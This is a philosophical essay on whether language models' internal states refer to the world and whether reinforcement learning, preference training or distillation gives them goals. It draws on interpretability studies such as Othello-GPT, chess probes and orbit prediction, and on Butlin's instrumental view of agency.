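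Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for *referential grounding*, their term for the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. First, the state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes. They point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Second, selection or learning must have favoured the state because it carries that information, a condition close to Dretske's. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues that Coelho Mollo and Millière have not solved the problem.

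The comparison with uranium still leaves a difficulty about indication. Williams notes that people often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. A state that responds to the word might at best indicate that the writer is describing coconuts, which is more than indicating a spelling but much less than indicating a coconut.

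Facts that never change raise a different problem, because without variation there is no correlation for training to use. Warsaw has been Poland's capital for nearly the whole period in which people wrote the training text, so no state in the network can have varied with whether it was. But capitals do vary from country to country, and a network might have states whose relations to one another match the relations between countries and capitals. Williams calls such a match a *structural correspondence*. His best-known example from biology is the place cells in a rat's brain, each active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern among the cells resembles a map, and rats may use it to plan routes, according to several models of navigation. Dretske built his account on indication, so it has to be extended to cover maps like this one. The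 natural extension is to require that learning gave the pattern its role because the pattern matched the layout of the places.

### The same problem for animals

Ludwig's point that a reward affects an animal only through its senses also counts against the sceptical argument. The stimuli that reach the senses are *proximal*, unlike the distant things that cause them. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found that hungry rats would learn to get water sweetened with saccharin, which has no food value. The reward was evidently the sweet taste rather than nourishment.

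The first step of the sceptical argument can also be applied to Dretske's rat. The feedback responds to sensations in the rat's mouth, and the only signals from the lamp are those that reach the rat's eyes. So the rat's state C would be about a pattern of eye stimulation that comes before a taste, not about the light. By the same reasoning, a person's belief about beer in the fridge would be about sensations. Ludwig meant this as a difficulty for Dretske, and a sceptic could accept that Dretske's theory fails for both rats and networks. But someone who thinks the theory works for rats can't reject it for base models just because their feedback is proximal.

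Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do throughout their lives, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far more information about the world than a language model has, but its feedback would depend only on the recordings, so the sceptical argument would apply to it in full. They conclude that giving a model images or a robot body does not by itself make its states about the world, and that what matters is how the model learned.

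One objection to the comparison with animals is that a rat's movements change the world, while a network's predictions in pretraining do not. But Pavlov's dog had no influence over whether it got meat, and its state still seems to be about the bell. Another objection is that evolution gave rats a liking for sweetness because sugar is nourishing, so the connection between their feedback and food is no accident. Dretske could not easily say this, since he denied that natural selection explains the wiring of an individual animal. It is also no accident that text reflects the world, because people often write to tell one another about it.

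A more promising difference is that an animal can usually reach the same object in several ways. A rat can see, smell and touch its food, and these stimuli have little in common except the food that causes them. Dretske's earlier theory similarly required a learner to discard the details of each particular view of a bird. Some states of a network may pass a similar test. If a state responded to a full moon in French diaries, English harbour logs and tables of dates, it would be hard to describe what these passages share without mentioning the moon, whereas a state that responded only to the words "full moon" could be explained by describing the words. We therefore have to examine particular states to find out whether they are about the world, since the comparison with animals does not show that base models have such states in general.

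### Places, colours and capitals

Researchers often begin with a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to read some property from a network's internal activity. In work first released in 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of language models. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the activity colour words produce in several models is arranged like the colours themselves, with similar colours closer together, though the resemblance was modest. It was unlikely to be due to chance.

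Findings of this kind show a correspondence, and Williams warns that correspondences are easy to find. Even when a correspondence isn't a coincidence, the network may be using something else. People write about similar colours in similar ways, so the statistics of colour words already resemble the arrangement of colours. A network that matched the statistics would therefore match the colours too, whether or not the colours separately helped explain its success. A probe can't distinguish these possibilities, and it may even detect a property that has no effect on the network's output.

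Researchers can at least show that a network uses some of its internal activity by changing that activity and observing the result. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied models that had to continue a list of countries and capitals. At certain layers, a model added a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activity, which changed the favoured answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing other countries, the answer often moved towards the right capital, such as "Beijing" for China, though in 37 per cent of cases the intervention had no effect. The experiment shows that these models use a relation between internal states to get from a country to its capital, but it doesn't show whether training kept the relation because of real capitals or because of how people pair the names.

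In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues intervened on states that seemed to encode latitude and longitude. They gave two models prompts that named a city and asked for its country. Pushing the internal activity away from the city's true coordinates made the models' answers much less accurate, while pushing it towards them helped only slightly. Williams argues that because neither model had received preference training, the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as text rather than how true they were. He also objects that they did not compare the effect of real geography with the effect of word statistics.

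He proposes an experiment that would do both. Australia's capital is Canberra, but people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often. Researchers could adjust a base model's activity so that its pattern fitted the real capitals more closely, then separately adjust it to fit the most common pairings of names, and measure how well the model predicted ordinary text in each case. If a closer fit to the real capitals improved prediction more, that would be good evidence that the finished model uses information about capitals and not merely about names. Since training shaped what the model uses, the result would also give some reason to think that training kept the pattern because it carries information about capitals, but testing that directly would require varying the training.

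### Board positions and players

Board games allow cleaner experiments because researchers know exactly what produces the text. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported on Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network's training data contained only the names of the squares played, in order, from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random.

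After training, the network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with about 93 per cent before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on games with that opening. A probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error of about 1.7 per cent.

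Li and colleagues then changed the network's activity so that, according to the probe, one disc had a different colour. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The two differed by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network must use something like a board to get from earlier moves to its prediction.

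Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a simpler probe worked well if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Adding vectors based on this distinction changed the predictions much as the earlier interventions had. Training may have produced these states because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once we describe the discs as "mine" and "theirs", so one set of connections can serve for every turn.

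In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Othello-GPT only in a footnote, as a possible case in which pretraining alone gives a state a function that involves a world. They anticipate the objection that a game is just a system of symbols, like logical words such as "and". They answer that a game has its own pieces, positions and rules, which are not part of the notation for recording moves.

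Othello supports part of the reply to the sceptic. The program that generated the games tracked a board to determine which moves were legal, so the position of the discs, at least in the program's memory, helped to determine every token. That is why a state that tracked the position lowered the loss. But the earlier moves in Othello completely determine the position, so a sceptic can say that the network computes a complicated function of the text, and that "board" is our name for the result. In 2024 a group including Adam Karvonen found that much of the computation seems to consist of many small rules, such as treating a square as empty if its name has not yet appeared. That rule is as easy to describe in terms of text as in terms of discs.

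Karvonen's own 2024 chess experiment is harder for the sceptic to redescribe. He trained a network to predict the next character in records of games between people. Probes could read both the position of the pieces and the skill of the players. When he added a vector associated with high skill, the network won up to 2.6 times as often. The largest gain came in games that began with random moves, which presumably resembled weak play.

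A player's skill is a fact about a person that the moves do not completely fix, since a strong player can have a bad day, but it affects which moves come next. A state that estimated skill would therefore reduce prediction error, because skilled and unskilled people play differently. The intervention also shows that pretraining had not made winning the standard of success, because the network predicted weak moves when the earlier ones looked weak, although it could play better. Similarly, Williams's imagined model could name the right capital but gives the answer a poor geographer would write. The network could use the first moves to predict quite different later ones because the same players made both, and their skill explains the connection. This counts against a sceptic's claim that the state is about "moves of the sort strong players make".

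### Orbits and the limits of good prediction

That something in the world shapes a network's data doesn't guarantee that the network will come to track it. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this with planets. They trained a network to predict the next position of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. If the network had already formed a state that tracked force, it should have needed little help to get from there to Newton's law,

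F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The network predicted the forces badly. The formula the researchers fitted to its predictions made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas. Gravity had shaped every path in the training data, but training seems not to have produced a state that tracked gravity in a form the network could easily use for a new task.

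A network can predict smooth motion without tracking forces. If a planet's last three positions along one axis were 0, 1 and 4, a simple rule for continuing the curve gives 3 × 4 − 3 × 1 + 0 = 9. The rule does not use mass, distance or gravity. We have no particular reason to think the network used this rule, but it shows how an easier method can remove the need for a state that tracks the underlying cause. If such a state appeared later, it would have little error left to reduce, just as Kamin's rats learned little about a light when a noise already predicted the shock.

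Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello, further training networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones. This fits how the networks had learned, because two positions with the same legal moves are equivalent for predicting the next move, so training puts little pressure on a network to distinguish them. A state learned this way might be about which moves are legal rather than where all the discs are. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 blog post on their paper, raise the general possibility that a model's states have content that does not match human concepts, because training selects for distinctions other than the ones people make.

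The results don't conflict with the earlier Othello interventions, which showed that a network uses board-like states when it predicts moves. The newer tests measure what a network can readily learn next from a few examples. Failing them is evidence against a general-purpose state that tracks the whole board or the force of gravity, but not evidence that the states are only about tokens. A network that predicts orbits may understand gravity poorly, or not at all, and still track where the planets are.

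An experiment from 2026 comes closer to testing why training keeps a state. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues had a network predict positions in an orbit as continuous quantities. When they also added noise to the earlier positions, the network learned to fit ellipses to the paths. When they then limited it to the most recent positions, it formed states that tracked forces. The network could no longer rely on the shape of the whole orbit, and the force became more useful for prediction.

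Gravity shaped the paths in both versions, so its influence on the data can't by itself explain the difference. The versions differed in whether tracking the force helped the network to predict. The reply to the sceptic should therefore say that a condition in the world explains why a state survived training only if the state's correlation with that condition reduced error that the network's other states had left. For a language model trained on ordinary text, nobody has yet run this kind of test on a state that seems to be about, say, the capital of Poland. The test would require retraining the model on text in which the cities commonly paired with countries' names differ from the real capitals, and checking which of the two its states track.

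### What preference training adds

Many philosophers who doubt that pretraining alone gives a model's states content about the world think that preference training, in which people's judgements of the model's replies determine its reward, can do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière made this their main argument in 2023. They distinguish a language model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from any *ultimate* functions it serves by doing so. They argue that when people rank replies partly by whether they are true, training favours true ones, so the model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements. If it then says something false, it has failed by a standard that refers to the world.

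Williams agrees. Preference training selects against false or senseless replies because they are false or senseless, while pretraining would keep them if they were probable. If Poland moved its capital, a preference-trained assistant would be wrong to answer "Warsaw", however many people still wrote it.

Williams and Grindrod both discuss the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which treats pretraining alone as a more speculative route and applies it mainly to games. Coelho Mollo and Millière's June 2025 revision gives this route a larger place, as the second of two arguments, and supports it with studies of what happens inside networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the journal version, argues that language models can meet both of its conditions. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière still call the argument from preference training the most straightforward, and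 they defend pretraining alone more tentatively, mainly for domains with strict rules. So it would be wrong to cite them for the view that only preference training can connect a model's states to the world.

Grindrod doubts that preference training separates states that have content from states that have none. Models such as GPT-3 were already impressive without it, and it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure made that difference. The claim that the procedure is marginal has lost some force because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, later stages of training have become increasingly central to what models can do. A short stage of learning can also be decisive in principle. The rat's C existed before the experiment, and a few dozen rewarded presses gave it a new function.

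But Grindrod is right that competence came first, which is a problem for the view that *only* preference training supplies content. If the states a model uses to answer geography questions already matched the real layout of the world before preference training, something other than that training must explain the match. Preference training may explain why the model now uses those states to give true answers.

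If the sceptical argument applies to pretraining, it also applies to preference training, where the world affects the parameters only through the replies and their scores. A reward model takes only text as input, and the people whose choices trained it could respond only to what they believed. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters share a popular misconception and prefer the reply that repeats it. In the usual formula for turning preferences into scores, the false reply then scores higher than the true one by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training makes the false reply more probable. If the raters look up the answer first, the same procedure favours the true reply. Whether preference training directs a model towards the facts therefore depends on how the facts influenced the raters, just as the content that pretraining gives depends on how the facts influenced the writers. Anyone who accepts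 indirect influence through raters has little reason in principle to reject it through writers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested in 2023 that a prompt could also set a standard of truth, even for a base model. In a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, a prompt gave a model a few colour words with their numerical colour codes, and the model had to give the code for a new word. GPT-3 did well. The right answer depends on the colour, so the task seems to go beyond predicting likely text. But the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. On Dretske's account, the prompt is more likely to use content the states already have than to give them new content.

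Preference training changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose a base model has a state about Poland's capital, and training kept that state because it matched the actual capital. If the capital moves to Kraków, the state is wrong, but the answer "Warsaw" is still a good prediction of what people write. In an assistant that preference training rewarded for true answers, the answer is wrong too.

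## Whether only reinforcement learning gives a system goals

A network could have states about Poland or the moon and still have no goals. Dretske meant his conditions to cover action as well as content. On his view, if learning has recruited a state to control an output, the output is an action, and a system that performs actions is an agent. Butlin thinks this counts too many systems as agents. He adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which is how much an output helps bring about later success. Since he holds that all agents and only agents have goals, this is also a proposal about which systems have goals.

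### AlexNet and DQN

Butlin's counterexample to Dretske is the image classifier AlexNet, which meets all three of Dretske's conditions but doesn't seem to pursue anything. Dretske could have rejected this intuition, but Butlin supports it by comparing AlexNet with a system that is a better candidate for agency.

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues reported on DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. Its inputs were the screen's pixels and changes in the score, and its outputs were the moves available to a human player. Engineers trained it on each game separately, and it lost its ability to play one game when they trained it on another.

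The feedback did not specify which move was correct. A good move may leave the score unchanged and still be necessary for reaching a position where points are available. DQN therefore learned to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and favoured actions with high estimates. After a move, the program adjusts the estimate in the direction of the temporal difference error,

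R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that moving left scores nothing but leads to a position where firing scores 10 and ends the game, while moving right scores 5 and ends the game at once. Every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity each adjustment removes the whole error. The first time the system moves left, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. It then fires, and the error of 10 raises the estimate for firing to 10. The next time it moves left, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. This raises the estimate for moving left to 9, which is more than the estimate for moving right can reach, even though moving left itself scores nothing.

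AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its label for one image has no effect on which image comes next. Even if it did, training compares each output only with the correct label for that image, so it could not take the effect into account.

Butlin calls his proposal the instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if:

- learning is part of the process that makes it respond to particular inputs with particular outputs, at least some of the time; and
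- this process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs lead from one input to the next influences it, and that it functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

AlexNet learns but is not sensitive to instrumental value. A robot programmed to move efficiently through one particular maze takes steps that help it later, but it has learned nothing.

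Several kinds of reinforcement learning besides DQN's qualify. R-Max keeps a table of which state tends to follow each action and another of the reward in each state. It calculates a few steps ahead and takes the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays whole episodes, averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, and favours the actions with the highest averages. The system keeps no record of where its actions lead, but where they lead affects the totals, and Butlin thinks this is enough. His view matters for language models because much of their reinforcement learning is also based on the result of a whole reply.

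Reward alone is not enough to make a system an agent, however. In a bandit problem, a system must find out which of several slot machines pays best. Its choices don't change the situation it faces next, so it has no influence on later inputs that it could exploit. Butlin concludes that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. He also excludes programs that plan with a model their programmer provided, because they don't learn.

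Dretske's rat faces something close to a bandit problem, since the light comes on whatever the rat does, and pressing the lever while it is on brings a reward almost at once. But the rat has to walk to the lever, press it and go to the food, and only the last step gets it food. On Butlin's view, this sequence of actions matters more than the reward.

### Functions and goals

Butlin distinguishes AlexNet, which has only a function, from DQN, which has a goal. A system with either one can do well or badly at what it does. A glacier has neither, so it can't interact with its surroundings well or badly. A heart can pump well or badly, but it isn't an agent. Like the heart, AlexNet has a function, which is to classify images, but it doesn't pursue a goal.

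Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. Butlin mentions a hose that keeps leaking because the gas overcomes anyone who tries to fix it, though poisoning people isn't the leak's function. To deal with such cases, Butlin builds on Shea's view, which counts natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions because both can build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes.

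A function belongs to a feature, such as a heart or a combination of weights, while a goal belongs to a whole system, because the system is what interacts with an environment over an episode. DQN's training uses information about what followed each move to make high scores more likely. We can therefore explain why DQN moves left by citing the points that this tends to make available later, but we can't explain AlexNet's output "panda" this way.

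This is a thin notion of a goal. Butlin doesn't mean that the system has an outcome in mind, or that its behaviour is goal-directed rather than habitual in the psychologist's sense. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment do something closer to acting for reasons. Desire requires still more, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing*, a set of lecture slides on his later work. The slides give the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he finds, though he sees nothing good in doing so. The urge guides what he does, but it hardly seems to be a desire.

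A goal in this sense also doesn't guarantee that a system will seek reward in unfamiliar situations. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that several reasons for expecting reinforcement learning to produce agents are weak, including the fact that a system's current behaviour often affects what it trains on next. The post is about how trained systems will behave, whereas Butlin's claim is about the standard that applies to them, so a network could have the goal of earning reward, in his sense, and be bad at earning it.

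### When likely text earns little

Butlin concludes that foundation models, by which he means networks trained to predict text, are not agents. In pretraining, their outputs don't affect their later inputs, so they can't learn to exploit such effects. This is easy to miss when people use a base model to extend a prompt, because each token it produces then becomes part of its next input. Choosing tokens for their later effects could be useful in that setting, but pretraining did not train the model to do this.

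Butlin allows that a base model might learn to look ahead, picking a word partly by considering which words could follow it. He denies that this would be agency if it served only to make the next prediction more accurate. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, another forum post, takes a similar view of what agency requires. Its author knew of no raw GPT-like model that had taken unrewarded steps for the sake of something later.

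A small example separates the two kinds of learning. Suppose that in the training text a certain prompt continues with token A 90 per cent of the time and with token B 10 per cent of the time. Each token begins a longer path, and a score comes only at the end. Paths through A earn 0.2 and paths through B earn 1. A network that has learned to predict the text, and draws tokens from its own probabilities, picks A nine times in ten. Its average score is

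0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

If it always took the most probable token, it would do even worse and average 0.2.

Now suppose we train the network on the score. If p is the probability of A, the average score is 0.2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p, and the average push on A's logit is −0.8p(1 − p), which is −0.072 at p = 0.9. The push is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the network moves towards B and its average score approaches 1. If paths through A had earned 1 and paths through B 0.2, the reward learner would have moved towards A, while the predictor would have learned the same thing as before.

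In practice the two are closer, because developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* describes the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents kept near a purely predictive base policy by such a penalty. With a penalty weight of β, training multiplies the original odds of B by e^(0.8/β). If β is 0.2, the probability of B rises from 10 to about 86 per cent. If β is 1, it rises only to about 20 per cent, and the average score is 0.36. A strong penalty can therefore leave a reward-trained model behaving mostly like the predictor it started as, even though its training was sensitive to each path's score. That fits Butlin's view that a system becomes an agent gradually.

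### Fine-tuning methods

The conclusion about pretraining also applies to supervised fine-tuning. The people who wrote the demonstrations may have been trying to help someone, but during training the network always continues from the demonstration's text, whatever it predicted, and no score for a finished reply affects the weights. If nine in ten demonstrations in the toy case began with A, the network would learn to begin with A nine times in ten.

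Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is harder to place. Developers take pairs of replies to the same request, in which a rater has marked the better one, and train the network on the pairs directly, without a reward model. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where π is the probability that the network gives a reply, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Suppose raters prefer the B reply in the toy case 69 per cent of the time, which is the rate that the usual formula gives for a difference of 0.8 in reward. With β at 0.2, the probability of B settles at 86 per cent, as it does under reinforcement learning with the same penalty.

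A judgement of the whole reply therefore changes the probability of its first token, as instrumental value requires. But in the basic form of direct preference optimisation, the network produces no text during training, and the pairs of replies may come from other models. Butlin writes that a language system can't produce outputs for the sake of later ones unless it has had training in which its outputs affected its inputs. The basic method doesn't meet that standard. His formal conditions are looser, because they require only that information about such effects influence the learning, and scored recordings contain that information. The looser conditions seem better, because if DQN had learned entirely from recordings of other players' moves and scores, it would still have come to favour moving left because of the points that follow. Direct preference optimisation meets these conditions,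 and does so more clearly when developers draw new pairs from the network between rounds of training.

Reinforcement learning from preferences raises a different question, because its status depends on what counts as one output. The network receives a request, writes a reply and gets a score, and the next request has nothing to do with the reply. If the whole reply is one output, this is a bandit problem, and Butlin's criterion excludes it. If each token is an output, the network goes through a sequence in which every token changes the next input and the reward comes at the end. The mathematics can't settle the matter, since

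log p(reply) = Σ log p(token | request and earlier tokens),

and multiplying the gradient of either side by the reward gives the same change to the weights.

The network produces a reply one token at a time, which gives some reason to count tokens rather than whole replies. It computes probabilities for one token, draws it, and takes it as input before computing probabilities for the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible replies of a hundred tokens, and the network never chooses among them all at once.

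The value of a token also depends on what the network does afterwards. In a variant of the toy case, a reply beginning with B earns 1 if it ends well and 0 if it ends badly, and the network at first ends only a tenth of such replies well. B is then worth 0.1 on average, less than A's 0.2, so training at first makes B less probable. But the occasional successes also train the network to end these replies well. Once it does so more than a fifth of the time, B is worth more than A, and training starts to make B more probable. A description in terms of whole replies gives the same totals but doesn't show why B became less probable and then more probable.

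Butlin has used both descriptions. In 2022 he denied that comparing several complete sentences before producing one made translation systems agents, partly because their outputs were whole sentences. His later view, reported in the lecture slides, is that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a chatbot sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens, although the training covers one prompt at a time and not a conversation. The later view is more plausible for a network that writes token by token. It also limits the goal, because such training does not reward a reply for its effect on what the user says next.

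Training on checkable answers gives the same structure a much longer sequence. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company produced a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, each with a stretch of reasoning followed by an answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format, but did not score the reasoning itself. Each output's reward then became an advantage,

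Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

which applied to every token in that output. Leaving format aside, if 4 of the 16 answers were correct, each token of a correct output would get about +1.73 and each token of an incorrect one about −0.58.

During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning grew longer, it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. The word wasn't itself rewarded. It presumably spread because outputs in which the model rechecked its work were more likely to end in a correct answer, which would make it a clear case of learning for instrumental value. The method gives useless tokens in a successful output the same credit as useful ones, so one can't infer that every habit the model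 acquired helped it. Like Monte Carlo control, the method learns from final results without estimating the value of each step, and it meets Butlin's conditions. The pretraining methods that reward a model for reasoning before it predicts a token probably meet them for the same reason.

Multi-turn training with tools is the clearest case. When a model runs a command or opens a file, its next input depends on the computer's response as well as the tokens it has just written. Opening a file may earn no reward but still reveal the line of code that needs fixing. Conversations can work the same way if the reward covers the whole exchange. Suppose raters score a clarifying question at 0.3 and an immediate guess at 0.5, but an answer given after the question at 0.9. Training on single replies would favour the guess, but training on the final answer would favour asking the question first. If developers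 rewarded each turn separately, choosing replies in even a long conversation would be a series of unrelated problems.

### Copies of reward-trained models

Some people conclude that reinforcement learning can't be necessary for agency, because any fixed way of playing a game is a function from states to actions, and supervised learning can copy that function given enough examples. Butlin replies that the copy is not an agent, however well it plays. Instrumental value explains the moves of the original system, trained by reinforcement learning, because its learning was sensitive to that value. It explains the copy's moves only by explaining how the training data came about. If the original had learned to play badly, the same supervised training would have copied its bad moves.

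DeepSeek released copies of roughly this kind. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters distilled from R1, DeepSeek's main reasoning model. DeepSeek took existing Qwen models and gave them supervised training, in place of reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 samples it had curated with R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the distilled model with 32 billion parameters answered 72.6 per cent of the AIME 2024 questions correctly, compared with 47.0 per cent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning.

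On Butlin's criterion, the model that scored 47.0 per cent has the goal of reaching correct answers, but the student that scored 72.6 per cent does not, at least if its starting model was not trained with reinforcement learning. Both write out long reasoning before they answer, and assuming that the student is trying to solve a new problem is a good way to predict what it will do. So it seems odd to deny the student a goal that the less successful model has.

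DeepSeek's method of selecting data makes the verdict odder. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that between R1's stages of reinforcement learning, a partly trained version generated candidate outputs and the developers kept the best for supervised training. A model can learn from consequences through this kind of selection. In the toy case, let the scores be chances of success, so that paths through A succeed a fifth of the time and paths through B always succeed. If a network trains only on its own successes, each round multiplies the odds of B by five, and the probability of B rises from 10 per cent to about 36, 74 and 93. This network meets Butlin's criterion. A second network could reach 93 per cent in a single stage by training on replies from the first network after its last round, but Butlin would say that the second network had no goal.

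Goals would be too easy to acquire if the student had them because the whole process that produced it, including R1's training and the selection of R1's outputs, was sensitive to instrumental value. In parts of the Amazon, people soak, scrape and boil bitter cassava for days, which removes a poison. A child who learns the steps by copying may not know the poison exists. The steps have the function of removing it, because people who left them out tended to suffer, but removing the poison is not the child's goal. Supervised training could similarly pass on the function of R1's habits without passing on a goal.

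A copied file of weights differs from the student because it has the same connections that the original's successes and failures formed. The student started with other weights and formed its own connections by predicting R1's text.

Butlin's argument is weaker against a student that reasons. He rejects accounts based on what happens just before an output, partly because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning then, which makes the two hard to distinguish on such accounts. R1's students, however, produce thousands of tokens of reasoning. On his own theory, reasoning can also supply the sensitivity, as it does in R-Max, which learns how its environment works and then chooses actions by calculating their results. He suggests that a chatbot built on a foundation model could act instrumentally if it could predict a user's responses, evaluate the possible conversations and choose accordingly.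 According to the slides, he later treated chatbots without fine-tuning as borderline, depending on how systematically they learn from the text in their context.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and makes the essence of agency a present ability to model what the outcomes of one's actions would be. If R1 and its student both had this ability, both would be agents, whatever their histories.

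Supervised copying may teach more than a list of responses. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network predicting text can infer and represent properties of the agent who wrote it. A model trained to copy R1's reasoning might therefore have a state that represents what that reasoning was aimed at. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, models fine-tuned on examples of risky choices could describe themselves as taking risks, although the examples contained no such description. This suggests that the models had learned something general about the choices they copied, though being able to describe a policy is not the same as pursuing an outcome.

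Near-identical behaviour can also conceal a real difference. A student that had only learned which steps usually follow which would write "wait" where R1 writes it, whether or not there was anything to check, while one that was sensitive to the results of its reasoning would try something else when its steps stopped leading towards the answer. Researchers could test for this sensitivity by inserting an error of a kind absent from R1's samples into the student's partly finished solution, and observing whether it finds the error and tries another method. If it did so across many unfamiliar problems, the only reason left to give it and R1 opposite verdicts would be their different training histories. History may still determine which standard R1 acquired in training, but it would be a poor reason to say that the student was not trying to solve the problem. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and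 its implications for Generative AI* (2025) leaves to future research how distillation affects a model's values and personality, which cannot be judged from scores on mathematics problems.

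## What follows for the goals of base models

A base model learns from text by millions of people, most of whom wrote it for a purpose, such as winning an argument or selling a car, so the model's output often seems to have a purpose too. Butlin thinks that only the writers had purposes and that the base model has no goals, because pretraining is not sensitive to instrumental value. Others think the model has one goal, to predict text accurately. It might also have only the goals of whatever character it is writing at the time.

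### Accurate prediction as a goal

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung holds that the best way to predict what a sufficiently complex base model will do is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction. He uses "goal" in a minimal sense taken from Dennett. A system has a goal if it pursues some state in many kinds of situation and maintains that state despite disturbances, so that attributing the goal helps us predict or understand its behaviour. Bacteria have goals in this sense because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because saying that it aims at correct answers adds nothing to saying that it calculates.

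Karvonen's chess network shows the appeal of this view. After a weak opening it predicted weak moves, which is what we would expect if it were trying to continue the game record accurately rather than to win.

But it is hard to see why the base model should pass a test that the calculator fails. We can predict the same behaviour without mentioning a goal, by saying that the model gives the probabilities with which documents like this one continue. Dung could reply that a base model copes with disturbance, since its predictions adjust if someone fills a passage with spelling mistakes. But a calculator also copes with whatever numbers people type into it, and the difference looks like one of degree. Dung doesn't conclude much from attributing a goal to the base model either. He treats this as the lowest level of one of five dimensions of agency, and for another dimension, planning, he follows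 Butlin in requiring a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.

The phrase "accurate prediction" is also ambiguous. It could mean matching each prediction to the text so far, which is enough for Dung's remark, or it could mean keeping the total error low in any way available, including by writing text that is easy to predict.

### Whether a base model would steer towards easy text

Suppose that in a school story a teacher has just asked a pupil to speak. In 90 per cent of the training passages that begin this way, the pupil tells a joke, and in the other 10 per cent the pupil recites a multiplication table. Jokes are hard to predict, so the network's loss on them averages 3 per token, or 300 over the next hundred tokens. Its loss on tables averages 0.5 per token, or 50 over the same length.

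A base model writing the passage itself would always choose the table if its goal were low total error by any means. If it has no goals, it will choose the joke about nine times in ten. The character view also predicts the joke nine times in ten, unless something earlier in the story makes the table more likely for this pupil. The character view and the view that there are no goals therefore predict the same text but describe it differently.

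Ordinary pretraining does not reward the network for favouring the table, even though the table is easier to predict, because the network's predictions never change which tokens come next. If the network gives the joke its true probability of 0.9, its average loss on the choice is about 0.33. If it leans towards the table and gives each option 0.5, that loss rises to about 0.69. The average loss on the next hundred tokens is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 50 = 275 either way, because nine in ten documents continue with the joke whatever the network predicts.

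Pretraining never rewards a network for the log-probability it gives to tokens it wrote itself. If a procedure did, the network would do best by writing the same passage over and over with complete certainty.

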